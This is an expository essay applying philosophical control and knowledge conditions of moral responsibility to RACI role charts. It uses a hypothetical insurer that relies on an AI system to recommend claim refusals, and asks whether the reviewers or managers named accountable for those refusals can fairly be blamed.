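# Control and knowledge conditions of moral responsibility as tests for who is named accountable for AI-assisted decisions

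## What it means to name someone accountable

The philosophy of moral responsibility asks when it is fair to blame or praise a person for an act and its consequences. Accountability, as people in management and government use the word, is an arrangement under which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, who may then pass judgement. Both ideas apply when an organisation names somebody to answer for a decision. Banks, insurers and public offices now often do this when they let AI systems prepare or make decisions and name a manager or a reviewer to answer for the results. Most philosophers hold that blame is fair only if the person had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it, and naming someone accountable does not give them that control or knowledge.

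### The role chart

A role chart is a table that records who does each task, who approves it, who advises on it and who is told about it. The usual form is called RACI, for Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed. *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from the project office of the University of California, San Francisco, shows the usual layout, with job titles along the top, tasks down the left side and letters in the cells. R marks the person who does the work, and A marks the person "ultimately accountable for the work or decision being made". C marks anyone whose input the others must seek before the decision, and I marks anyone they must tell afterwards.

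A row can have any number of Cs and Is. UCSF discourages a second R, suggesting a lower-case r for people who only help, and rules out a second A. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of how different disciplines understand accountability, likewise describes the holder of the A as the one person with "yes or no authority" over the activity, although several people may share the R. The rule is there because if two managers each hold an A, each can blame the other. It also rests on the assumption that whoever answers for the task can in fact say yes or no to it.

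Some RACI tables allow more than one A on a row. In the table in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), two As on a row stand for a dual signature. More oddly, the table assigns both the R and the A for detecting deadlocks between agents to a "mediator", which the model lists as a "system role" next to posts such as policy auditor. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) would object. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, they hold that an AI system can have tasks but no duties: no legal ones, because no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral ones, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. The notation still allows the entry, because the A is a status that whoever draws up the chart can assign to anyone, including a manager who has never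 seen the system at work.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

English speakers use "responsible" for several different relations, and arguments about blame often go wrong because people shift from one to another. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these senses with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* examines phrase by phrase. The captain was in charge of everyone on board, but he drank every night of his last voyage, and the ship was lost. He blamed the winter storms. Doctors thought him sane, a criminal court convicted him of negligence, a civil court held him liable for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. Hart used "responsible" in making each of these points.

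The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety in the sense that it was his job. Hart's role sense covers the duties that come with a place in an organisation. He used "place" broadly enough to include two friends on a mountaineering trip, one of whom looks after the food and the other the maps. A soldier ordered to pick up a single piece of litter has a duty, but Hart doubted that anyone would call it a responsibility. He guessed that the word suits fairly complex duties that need care over a long period. The A on a role chart usually assigns a responsibility of this kind.

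A storm can be responsible for a shipwreck in the sense of having caused it, though it has no duties and deserves no blame. People can also cause harm without being to blame. Johnson, in *Responsibility: Anglo-American Perspectives*, gives the case of a driver who causes an accident by failing to stop at a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. Porter and colleagues suggest a broad test of causation, on which something counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By that test, the drinking and the storms may both have caused the shipwreck, and an accident with a long history will have many causes.

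Johnson explains blameworthiness in terms of the other senses of responsibility. Her example is a bank's night guard who forgets to check a door and so lets in a burglar. The guard has the ordinary adult capacity to understand and control what he does, he failed to do something his role required, and the failure helped bring about the theft. If any of these conditions is missing, the case for blaming him weakens or fails.

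Legal liability and blame do not always go together. Johnson notes that a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Conversely, Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, points out that a person who carelessly breaks your vase is to blame for it but has not committed criminal damage in English law, which requires intention or recklessness.

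Hart divided the senses of responsibility slightly differently. He treated moral and legal liability as two halves of one sense and made capacity the fourth, which is what the doctors were judging when they examined the captain. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, lists role, cause, law and morality instead, as do Porter and colleagues, who assume that the people involved are of sound mind. Their division suits role charts better, because a head of department's sanity is seldom in dispute. Porter and colleagues also say that a person must have caused a harm to be morally responsible for it and, where an organisation has assigned roles properly, must have had a duty in the matter. Neither condition is sufficient, so an investigator who has identified the duty-holder knows whom to question but has not yet established blame.

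### Accountable, answerable, blameworthy

"Accountable", like "responsible", has many meanings. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. In Gary Watson's usage, as Tognazzini explains it, a person is accountable for an act if they really deserve resentment or punishment for it, which a role chart cannot establish. In the organisational sense, a person is accountable if an organisation or a law has assigned them to answer for the outcome. Porter and colleagues use Watson's sense, while RACI guides use the organisational one. "Blameworthy" is a safer word for Watson's sense because readers are unlikely to think that an employer can make someone blameworthy by assigning them a role.

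Answerability lies between the two. Duff imagines that you come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a man tells you he drove into it. You may demand an explanation, and you may criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. But you may not blame him yet, because he may have swerved to avoid a small boy who had run into the road, or the steering may have failed on a car he had maintained with care. If it turns out that he swerved to avoid a snail, you may blame him. On Duff's account, having to answer creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough answer defeats.

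Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that even this makes blame too central, or at least that Hart did. Gardner holds that the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to give reasons for what one did, whether they justify it or only excuse it, and that people often want to know who was responsible simply so they can ask why. A man who is shoved into a bystander ordinarily has no reasons to give, because he was moved much as an object would be.

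Practice in public administration supports the distinction between accountability and blame. Cranefield and Oren report an analysis by Schillemans that splits an accountability process into an information phase, a debating phase and a judgement phase. Blame has a place only in the judgement phase, where a tribunal or board can instead order the error corrected, award compensation, or change the procedure to prevent a recurrence. A manager may therefore be accountable for thousands of decisions, and answer for them every quarter, without being blameworthy for any of them. Conversely, an engineer who hides a known fault can be blameworthy for the result even if no chart names the engineer.

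### Two conditions, and why they can serve as a test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* reports that most theorists agree on at least two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person had enough influence over the act or outcome. The epistemic condition requires that the person was aware of enough, or could have been. Duff illustrates the two conditions in turn with a Ming vase in your hall. I break the vase but am not to blame if I knock it over because a child has charged into me, or because someone has just put it behind the door I am opening. Philosophers have worked far more on control than on knowledge. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, repeats George Sher's observation that the long debate over free will left the knowledge condition comparatively neglected.

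Duff gives two reasons, both from criminal law, for insisting on the control and knowledge conditions. Punishment is a burden the state imposes by force, and people should have a fair opportunity to avoid it. A conviction also condemns, and only someone at fault deserves condemnation. Under one English offence he discusses, a person who causes polluting matter to enter controlled water is guilty even if they could not reasonably have known they were doing it. Duff calls such a conviction unjust. A manager who loses a post or a reputation over a failed decision suffers less than a convict, but the loss is still a burden and implies blame, so both reasons seem to apply to the manager too.

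This is why the conditions can be used to test a role chart. When an organisation marks a person Accountable, it tells that person, their colleagues and the public whom to hold to account if the task goes wrong. This implies that holding the person to account would be fair, which may be false. Anyone can check before any harm occurs by asking whether the person would meet the two conditions. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, ask public bodies for human lines of accountability that are both "clear and just". A RACI chart with one A per row makes them clear but does not ensure that they are just.

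One might reply that fairness was never the purpose. Cranefield and Oren cite writers who see accountability as a way to control subordinates or help an organisation learn from its errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces a philosophical version of this view to Moritz Schlick, who argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where to apply the incentive. The standard objection is that such a view could justify treating people as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent. The view also still depends on control and knowledge, because an incentive does nothing if the person cannot affect the outcome or cannot tell how to. A more modest reply is harder to dismiss. Perhaps the organisation promises only that the named person will explain what happened, and some charts may mean no more than that. But UCSF glosses the A as "the buck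 stops here", which seems to mean more than a duty to explain.

### The insurer

Suppose that an insurer uses an AI system to recommend whether to pay or refuse home claims, 1,200 of them a day. Four reviewers confirm the recommendations, 300 each. The head of claims is Accountable. A model-risk manager, whose work is to look for errors in the company's models, is Consulted. An outside vendor supplies the AI model and has no letter. The row of the chart looks like this:

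| Task | Claims reviewers | Head of claims | Model-risk manager | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or refuse a home claim | R | A | C | none |

The row is conventional. Policyholders have no column, which is normal for a chart of who does what, but a design for automated decisions can include the people affected. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) describes a prototype built around a bank's credit-scoring model, in which the customer could contest a decision through the same kind of interface that the business manager, data scientist, auditor and ethics lead used.

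One day the system recommends refusing a claim that the company ought to pay. A reviewer confirms the refusal, and a family has nowhere to live.

The word "responsible" covers several questions, and some of them have fairly quick answers here. The chart shows who has which role. The recommendation and the confirmation both helped cause the refusal, and earlier decisions about how to run the claims desk very likely did too. The insurer probably owes the family money under the policy, whoever was at fault. The family can certainly demand an explanation, and the head of claims has the job of giving it.

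Blame is hard to assign because everyone involved has a defence. The reviewer followed the procedure. Schmitz and Bryson describe a classic bureaucratic bargain in which officials give up much of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules, as long as they remain accountable to their superiors. Under that bargain, the question of blame moves up to the head of claims, who never saw the file. The model-risk manager gave advice but had no vote. The vendor's engineers did not decide how the insurer would use their model and had never heard of the family.

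Some of these defences may be good and others poor. Porter and colleagues warn that people in such cases tend to blame the nearest human operator, whose failure to step in is easiest to see. Here that would be the reviewer. The chart points to the head of claims instead. Which of them, if either, is to blame for what happened to the family?

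## What the named person must be able to do

Whether the reviewer or the head of claims is to blame for the family's refused claim depends partly on what each could have done about it. Philosophers disagree about how much control blame requires. The weakest version of the control condition requires only that the person helped cause the outcome. A stronger version also requires that the person could have done something else. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend another version, guidance control, which depends on how the person came to act and not on whether they had alternatives.

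Causal contribution is not enough, as the driver who has a heart attack at the stop sign shows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make a similar point in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* about people who are "in the loop" of an automated process. Such a person may do nothing but press a button when a light goes on, or may influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. The insurer's reviewers can act on one file at a time, but they have no say in how the model weighs evidence or how many files reach them.

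### Could they have done otherwise?

The stronger version is the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. It fits many everyday excuses, such as "I had no choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out David Widerker's argument for it. Suppose Trent coughs loudly during Maggie's lecture because a bug has flown into his mouth. If she complains, he can ask what she would have had him do, and if she has no answer, it seems wrong to blame him. An organisation that names someone accountable ought to be able to say what it would have had that person do instead.

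"Could" can refer to a general ability or to the ability to act in a specific situation. The encyclopedia's example is Tim, a healthy man who knows how to drive but is stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. He has the general ability to drive, but he cannot drive now. A job description that gives a manager "authority to overrule the system" describes a general ability. Whether the manager can overrule a particular decision depends on the software, the deadline and who else has to agree.

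Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. In one case, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to move him, but suppose he acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thought the threat then gives him no excuse. A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and watches him as he makes up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, whatever it takes to leave Jones no alternative. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

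Jones could not have done otherwise, but he acted just as he would have if Black had not been there, so Frankfurt concluded that he is just as responsible. Circumstances can make an act unavoidable without causing it, and a fact that did not influence what someone did is a poor excuse for doing it. Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

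Frankfurt noted that a machine could take Black's place, which makes his case similar to that of the claims desk. Suppose the insurer's software has a rule, unknown to the reviewers, that restores the refusal whenever a reviewer overrules a recommendation to refuse a large claim. A reviewer sees from the family's file that the policy covers the damage, but confirms the refusal anyway because it is nearly time to go home. On Frankfurt's reasoning, the hidden rule does not excuse the confirmation, because it had no effect on the reviewer's choice. A colleague who has watched the software reverse every overruling for a month, and confirms only for that reason, has a much better excuse, though she might still be expected to report the problem.

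Critics of Frankfurt ask how Black can know what Jones is about to do. If some earlier sign guarantees Jones's choice, philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have chosen otherwise. Derk Pereboom replies with a case in which Joe is deciding whether to cheat on his taxes. Joe could refrain only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and a device in his brain would make him cheat the moment one did. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats on his own. Philosophers have not settled whether cases like this succeed.

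The insurer's software avoids the problem because it waits until the reviewer has acted, so it doesn't need to predict anything. But this makes the case weaker than Frankfurt's. Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room, finds a friend there and gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the man could not have left but could have decided to try. Similarly, the reviewer could have overruled the recommendation, though the family would have received the same letter. It is easy to blame the reviewer for confirming the refusal, but much harder to say whether the reviewer is also to blame for the family's loss.

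### Guidance control

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, describes a driver who turns right without knowing that his steering is broken and that the car would have gone right even if he had tried to go left. Because he never tries, he guides the car exactly as he would guide a working one. Fischer says this driver has guidance control but lacks "regulative control", the power to make the car go somewhere else. The same is true of a student in a driving-school car with dual controls if the instructor is ready to force a right turn but never needs to. In Fischer's view, blame requires only guidance control.

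A person has guidance control of an act if the act comes from a decision process that is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. To test for responsiveness, one keeps the kind of process fixed and imagines circumstances in which the person has a good reason to act differently. Moderate responsiveness requires that the person would recognise such reasons in an understandable pattern, some of them moral, and would act on one in at least one case. A reviewer who would regard a broken window as grounds for paying a claim, but not a collapsed roof under the same policy, lacks such a pattern. The test does not require the person to always act on these reasons, because weak-willed and callous people would then escape blame. Requiring only that they act on one in some possible circumstance would be too lenient, because it would ignore how bizarre their other responses were.

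This helps to separate two reviewers whose records look identical. One reads the files and confirms a bad refusal out of indifference, but would overrule it if a journalist were asking about the case. The other clicks Confirm out of habit and would do so whatever the file contained. The indifferent reviewer has guidance control of the confirmation, and the other seems to lack it. It is hard to tell which process is at work, though. Fischer admits that he has no explicit criterion for telling processes apart, and one could describe the second reviewer's process as clicking by rote or as assessing claims under pressure. The second description makes it look more responsive. An employer could get some evidence by adding files with glaring errors to the queue and seeing whether the reviewer stops.

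The requirement that the process be the person's own is harder to define. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them because of those effects, and having good evidence for both beliefs. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold them to account for the result, and cannot blame the coin. A head of claims who chose to rely on the system is in much the same position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging as things that prevent a process from being a person's own. A screen that makes Confirm the default and hides Overrule two menus down is a nudge, but probably not one strong enough to excuse anyone.

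### Failing to stop something

Frankfurt's Jones acts, whereas people who oversee AI systems more often go wrong by failing to catch an error or to halt a system that is making errors. The best-known case of this kind comes from Fischer and Ravizza. John is walking along a beach and sees a child struggling in the water. He thinks he could easily save the child but cannot be bothered, so he walks on, and the child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks were patrolling the water and would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds that John may be to blame for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

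Fischer thinks responsibility does not require alternatives, yet John seems to escape blame for the death because he had none. Fischer answers that responsibility for a harm in the outside world has two conditions. The person's behaviour must come from their own reasons-responsive process, as John's does. The outcome must also be sensitive to that behaviour, so that it would have been different if the person had moved differently while the rest of the actual process stayed as it was. John controlled his walk along the beach, but he did not control whether the child died, because the sharks would have stopped any rescue.

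The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary example. Bob sees a man being beaten outside his house and decides that calling the police is not worth the trouble, without knowing that every phone in the city is dead. Similarly, a reviewer in an office might spot a wrong refusal and not bother to report it, without knowing that nobody reads messages sent to the address for reporting errors. The reviewer is to blame for not bothering. But the family's loss would have happened anyway, so blame for it belongs elsewhere, perhaps with whoever let the address lapse.

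The case is harder when the obstacle appears only in response to an attempt, as with the insurer's hidden rule. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, the sharks are in a pen, and a bad man will open the gate if anyone tries to rescue the child. They hold John responsible for not saving the child, because their test sets aside events that would have set off the harm but never happened, such as the opening of the gate. On that reasoning, the reviewer who never tried to overrule the software could be to blame for the family's loss, because the hidden rule was never triggered.

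Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, thinks that this is a mistake. He imagines a badly built pen whose gate would have given way when an excited shark rammed it. John would surely not be responsible then, and it is hard to see why it should matter that a man opens the gate instead. Clarke suggests that a person is responsible for not doing something only if they would have been able to do it if they had intended to. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* takes up a more radical argument, that there is no principled difference between the free sharks, the penned sharks and a case in which someone monitoring John's thoughts would have stopped him from even deciding to help. If so, John is not responsible for the child's death in any of them, although Frankfurt, Clarke and Fischer all think he is in the last. Fischer and Ravizza first said that responsibility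 for omissions requires alternatives although responsibility for acts does not, then withdrew the claim. In 2017 Fischer returned to a limited form of it, covering omissions that involve the outside world.

Clarke's test is the better one for people in oversight roles. It gives the natural answer about the hidden rule, which is that the reviewer is to blame for confirming the refusal but not for the family's loss. An organisation can also run the test in advance by overruling the system on a dummy claim and checking whether the payment goes through.

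Some overseers miss an error without deciding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas in which Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. He seems to owe an apology, but it is odd to say that he controlled his forgetting. Murray and Vargas reply that the processes that direct attention adjust to a person's aims and priorities, so they respond to reasons even when the person is not deliberating. This reply may also apply to a reviewer whose mind wanders during one important file. It is less convincing for a reviewer on the last of 300 files, because Randy had only one thing to remember.

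### Four powers

Whichever version of control is right, it is unfair to blame people for failing to prevent an outcome they had no way to affect. Sterz and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on human oversight, call an overseer's ability to affect a system and its results "causal power". For AI-assisted decisions, it helps to divide this ability into four powers, because they prevent different harms.

| Power | What it can prevent | What can make it empty |
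|---|---|---|
| Refuse one output | A wrong decision on one file | The software restores the recommendation |
| Change one output | A payment of the wrong amount | The form offers only Confirm or Overrule |
| Suspend the system | A fault that runs through many files | Nobody is available to decide claims by hand |
| Alter staffing or quotas | Errors that come from haste | Another department fixes the numbers |

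At the insurer, the reviewers have the first power and perhaps the second. If the model misreads plumbers' reports and refuses every claim for a burst pipe, a reviewer who notices can help the families whose files they review, but only somebody who can suspend the system can help the rest. If the head of claims can suspend it and knows about the fault, they are open to blame for the refusals that follow. If suspension requires the signature of a chief operating officer who is not on the chart, the A is in the wrong column, or at least the head of claims can be blamed only for not asking for it.

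Some of these powers exist only on paper. A pseudo-option is a choice that appears to be available but makes no difference to the outcome, like an Overrule button that the software ignores. Michael McKenna's work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a way to identify options that are too weak to support blame. A man who steals a colleague's lunch could have whistled a tune instead, but that alternative does nothing to explain why he is to blame. McKenna says an alternative is significant only if it was within the person's control, was morally less bad than what they did, and was something they could reasonably have considered. An emergency stop does not meet the third condition if nobody has told the head of claims about it. McKenna doubts that blame always requires a significant alternative, but an organisation that relies on an option to justify blaming someone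 should be able to show that the option was significant.

The named person also needs rules about when to use a power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which pilots follow by default in split-second emergencies but may override. Airlines have policies on when to do so, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is plainly ignoring the system. An insurer that gives its reviewers an Overrule button without such a policy can expect them not to use it.

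A person can also have a power that is difficult or dangerous to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Keyne, who hands his wallet to a mugger who has said "your money or your life". Keyne could have refused in the sense that he controlled his own arm, but in another sense he had no option, because any reasonable person values their life more than their wallet. According to the entry, there is no clear answer and no sharp line between mild and overwhelming pressure. A reviewer who will be sacked for overruling too often is somewhere between Keyne and a person with an ordinary dull job. The effort a task requires does not by itself excuse someone for not doing it. In a discussion of addiction, the encyclopedia notes that it is hard to get up early for work or to mark badly written essays, but nobody concludes that people lack control over whether they do so.

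Frankfurt also asks whether the person acted because of the threatened penalty. If a reviewer would have confirmed the refusal anyway, the threat of dismissal does not excuse them. Frankfurt conceded that this is hard to establish about anyone, and a reviewer also has a strong motive to misremember.

The burden of overruling an AI system also adds up over many decisions, which the philosophers' single cases do not show. Suppose each overruling takes twenty minutes of paperwork. That does not excuse failing to overrule once, but 24 overrulings would fill an eight-hour day. If the system gets 30 of a reviewer's 300 files wrong in a day, the reviewer can refuse any one of those outputs but not all of them, even by doing nothing else.

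### Authority and accountability in management

Managers have their own version of the control condition, usually stated as the rule that authority should match responsibility. The accounting version is the controllability principle, under which a company should judge managers only on results they can control. On this view, a plant manager should answer for waste on the factory floor but not for the world price of steel.

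Many companies do not follow the principle. *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation* (Simons, 2010) compared managers' span of control with their span of accountability in 102 field studies. Roughly, the span of control is the resources a manager controls, and the span of accountability is the results the manager must deliver. The two matched closely in only a small number of tasks and functions. In most situations accountability was wider, and Simons called the difference the "Entrepreneurial Gap". He thinks senior managers want this gap because managers who must deliver more than their own resources allow have to find new methods or win the help of other departments. *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (Simons and Dávila, 2021) followed the German company Henkel from 2008 to 2013 and reported that its leaders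 widened the gap on purpose to encourage initiative.

This argument is about incentives, as Schlick's was, so it may not justify blaming the head of claims for a refusal they could not have prevented. R. Jay Wallace, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, objects to such views that blame is directed at an individual for a past wrong, whereas incentives may be aimed at anyone whose behaviour they might change. For example, a company can fairly tie a manager's bonus to sales that depend partly on the weather, if the manager accepts the terms, without anyone thinking the manager is at fault when bad weather reduces sales.

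Still, the gap can support a narrower kind of blame. Simons's managers lack formal control but can often extend their influence by persuading people. If the head of claims could have got the quota lowered by asking and never asked, they are to blame for not asking and perhaps for what followed. If the request was bound to fail, John's case applies, and they are to blame at most for not trying.

It is also doubtful that the argument for a gap between accountability and control applies to claims handling. Simons found the two closely matched in "exploitation", meaning the efficient use of what a company already has, as opposed to the search for something new. Deciding 1,200 home claims a day under existing policies looks like exploitation, so an insurer following Simons's findings would have reason to give the head of claims control over what they answer for.

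### The moral crumple zone

When accountability exceeds control, the person blamed may be the one with the least power to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it.

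One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand and then returned the aircraft to them when it was unusually hard to fly.

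The idea of a moral crumple zone is a useful warning, but it cannot settle who is to blame. Calling someone a moral crumple zone assumes that they had too little control to deserve the blame, and that has to be established separately. Flight 447 is a hard case because the pilots' controls worked, and lowering the nose early enough would probably have saved the aircraft. Blame also doesn't always fall on the human. In Hohenstein and Jung's (2020) *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, people held conversations through a messaging app, with or without AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned less responsibility to their human partner if the AI had been suggesting replies.

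If the pilots of flight 447 have an excuse, it is probably ignorance rather than inability to save the aircraft. A stall warning sounded repeatedly as they fell, but they do not seem to have understood that the aircraft had stalled.

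## What the named person must know or be able to find out

Whether ignorance excuses the pilots of flight 447 depends on what a person must know to be morally responsible, which philosophers call the epistemic condition. They disagree about almost every part of it, including whether people can be to blame for harm they could have known about but did not.

People who approve AI recommendations often find the knowledge condition harder to meet than the control condition. For example, an insurer can give its reviewers an Overrule button in an afternoon, but enabling them to tell which of 300 recommendations to overrule is much harder.

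### Four things to be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall for no good reason. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Whether John is to blame seems to depend on his awareness of what he was doing, its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives.

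The named person must have been aware of the act under a description that fits it. Suppose a man presses a button that starts a treadmill and knocks over Mary, who is standing on it. If he took the button for a light switch, he did not know that he was starting a treadmill. If he knew about the treadmill but not that Mary was on it, he did not know that he was knocking her over. Either way he seems blameless, unless the mistake was his own fault. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of a hiring system. The system ranks her low because she is a Black woman, and Herbert has no way to find this out. He knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so in their view he is not to blame for discrimination.

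The insurer's reviewer knows that they are confirming a refusal, but perhaps not that the policy covers the claim. The head of claims runs the claims desk and does not decide files. The relevant description of what they do might be "running a desk that refuses every claim for a burst pipe", and a person could do that for a year without knowing it.

Philosophers disagree about what being aware of an act's moral significance requires. Some hold that the person must believe they are doing wrong. Others think the person need only be aware of the features that make the act wrong, such as the harm it does to someone. On both views, the person needs some facts about the case. A claims reviewer whose screen shows only a policy number, a sum and a recommendation cannot tell from it that a family has nowhere to live.

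The named person must also have had some idea of the consequences of their decision. This is usually easy for a reviewer, because a refused claim leaves a family without payment. It is much harder for a manager who approves an update to the model, because the update may change decisions on kinds of claims that nobody had in mind.

The requirement to be aware of alternatives is more controversial. Neil Levy argues that people are to blame for an act only if they believed that they had other options and understood what those options meant. Carolina Sartorio uses a variation on Frankfurt's cases to argue that someone who knows they could not have done otherwise may still be to blame, if that knowledge played no part in their decision. This seems true of a reviewer who knows that the software ignores every overruling but confirms a bad refusal out of spite. Levy's view fits ordinary cases better.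 If a reviewer thinks that Confirm and Overrule are the only options, because nobody has told them that they can refer a file to a specialist, it is unfair to blame them for not referring it.

### Belief, memory and foresight

A case from Gideon Rosen suggests that the awareness required for blame need not be knowledge. Dorfman wants to kill his wife and puts what he believes is arsenic in her tea. It is arsenic, and she dies. But the chemist who sold it to him is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so Dorfman has no good grounds for his belief and does not know that the powder is poison. He is as much to blame as if he had known. Many philosophers conclude that true belief is enough. Some also require the belief to be reasonable, and others do not require it to be true, because a person who does what they think is wrong defies morality as they understand it.

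This means that a person named in a role chart cannot escape blame by pointing out that nobody had proved the fault. Suppose the head of claims believes, because of two complaints and a hunch, that the system is refusing valid claims, and leaves it running. If the belief is true, the lack of a confirmed finding is a poor excuse. Even a suspicion may be enough for blame. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who admit that an act might well be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, because they ought to hold back when they are unsure what harm they may do.

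Another question is whether the belief has to be in the person's mind at the time. Suppose the insurer warned its reviewers in March that the model misreads plumbers' reports. In December a reviewer confirms a refusal based on such a report without thinking of the warning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which a person is consciously thinking, from dispositional beliefs, which a person would bring to mind under certain conditions. Michael Zimmerman holds that only occurrent beliefs count. He argues that a belief about wrongdoing makes someone culpable only if they acted on it or in spite of it, and that nobody can deliberately do either with a belief they are not thinking about.

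Zimmerman's opponents reply that people act on unspoken beliefs all the time. Someone who goes to the park for a break from work may also go because they believe the park is pleasant, without having that belief in mind. Zimmerman's rule also seems to excuse a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy, and to let people avoid blame by not asking themselves whether they are doing wrong.

If dispositional belief is enough, a record of the March training is fair evidence that the reviewer met the condition, provided they would still recall the warning if asked. If only occurrent belief counts, the record is very weak evidence, and the warning needs to appear on the screen next to the plumber's report. An insurer that puts it there does not have to settle which kind of belief is required.

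Philosophers also disagree about how specific a person's foresight of the harm must be. On a strict view, John is to blame for Mary's broken arm only if he thought that she would or might break it. On a looser view, it is enough that he thought somebody might come to harm. Manuel Vargas tests the looser view with Jeff the Jerk, a teenager who makes himself insensitive in order to win friends and, as an adult, is rude to someone without noticing. The adult seems blameworthy, though the teenager could hardly have foreseen that particular rudeness. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that he could have foreseen rudeness of that type.

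If the named person must foresee the particular harm, the A (for "accountable") on a role chart would be almost useless as a guide to blame, because nobody who runs a desk that decides 1,200 claims a day foresees what will happen to one family. On the looser view, foreseeing the type of harm is enough, so a head of claims who knows that the system refuses some valid claims has foreseen the kind of loss the family suffers.

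What the named person foresaw may still affect how much they are to blame. In *The Epistemic Condition*, Miller describes two doctors who prescribe a drug without checking the patient's chart, which puts the patient in hospital. One knew that skipping the chart could kill, and the other foresaw only a rash. Both may be to blame, but the doctor who knew the danger is more to blame. A head of claims who thought a wrong refusal meant a few weeks' delay is more like the doctor who foresaw only a rash.

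### Could have known

George Sher thinks that people can be to blame for things they were not aware of. In his example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, which has never taken long. This time a muddle over a punishment keeps her there for hours, and she forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. She meant no harm, and nobody could have predicted the delay, but she still seems blameworthy. Sher and others, known as capacitarians, conclude that a person meets the epistemic condition if they were aware of the relevant facts, or if they should and could have been aware of them given their abilities, their evidence and their opportunity to process it.

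When most organisations name someone accountable, they probably assume that the person should have known of a fault. For example, they say it was the job of the head of claims to know, and seldom say that the head did know.

The duties of the post explain why the person should have known, but it is harder to show that they could have known. On Sher's account, Alessandra could have remembered the dog if she would have done so in a suitable range of similar situations, but critics ask which situations count. If she would rarely remember a dog during a long dispute, it is doubtful that she could have that day. Levy adds that people do not control whether a thought comes to mind, so remembering is partly luck, and it is unreasonable to expect someone to be lucky.

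For a reviewer, planted errors can make the range more definite and help show whether the reviewer responds to the files at all. Catching 40 out of 50 at the ordinary pace is some reason to think the reviewer could have caught one they missed, while catching three is very little reason. For a head of claims, the equivalent test is whether an attentive reader of the same monthly reports would have noticed the refusals for burst pipes.

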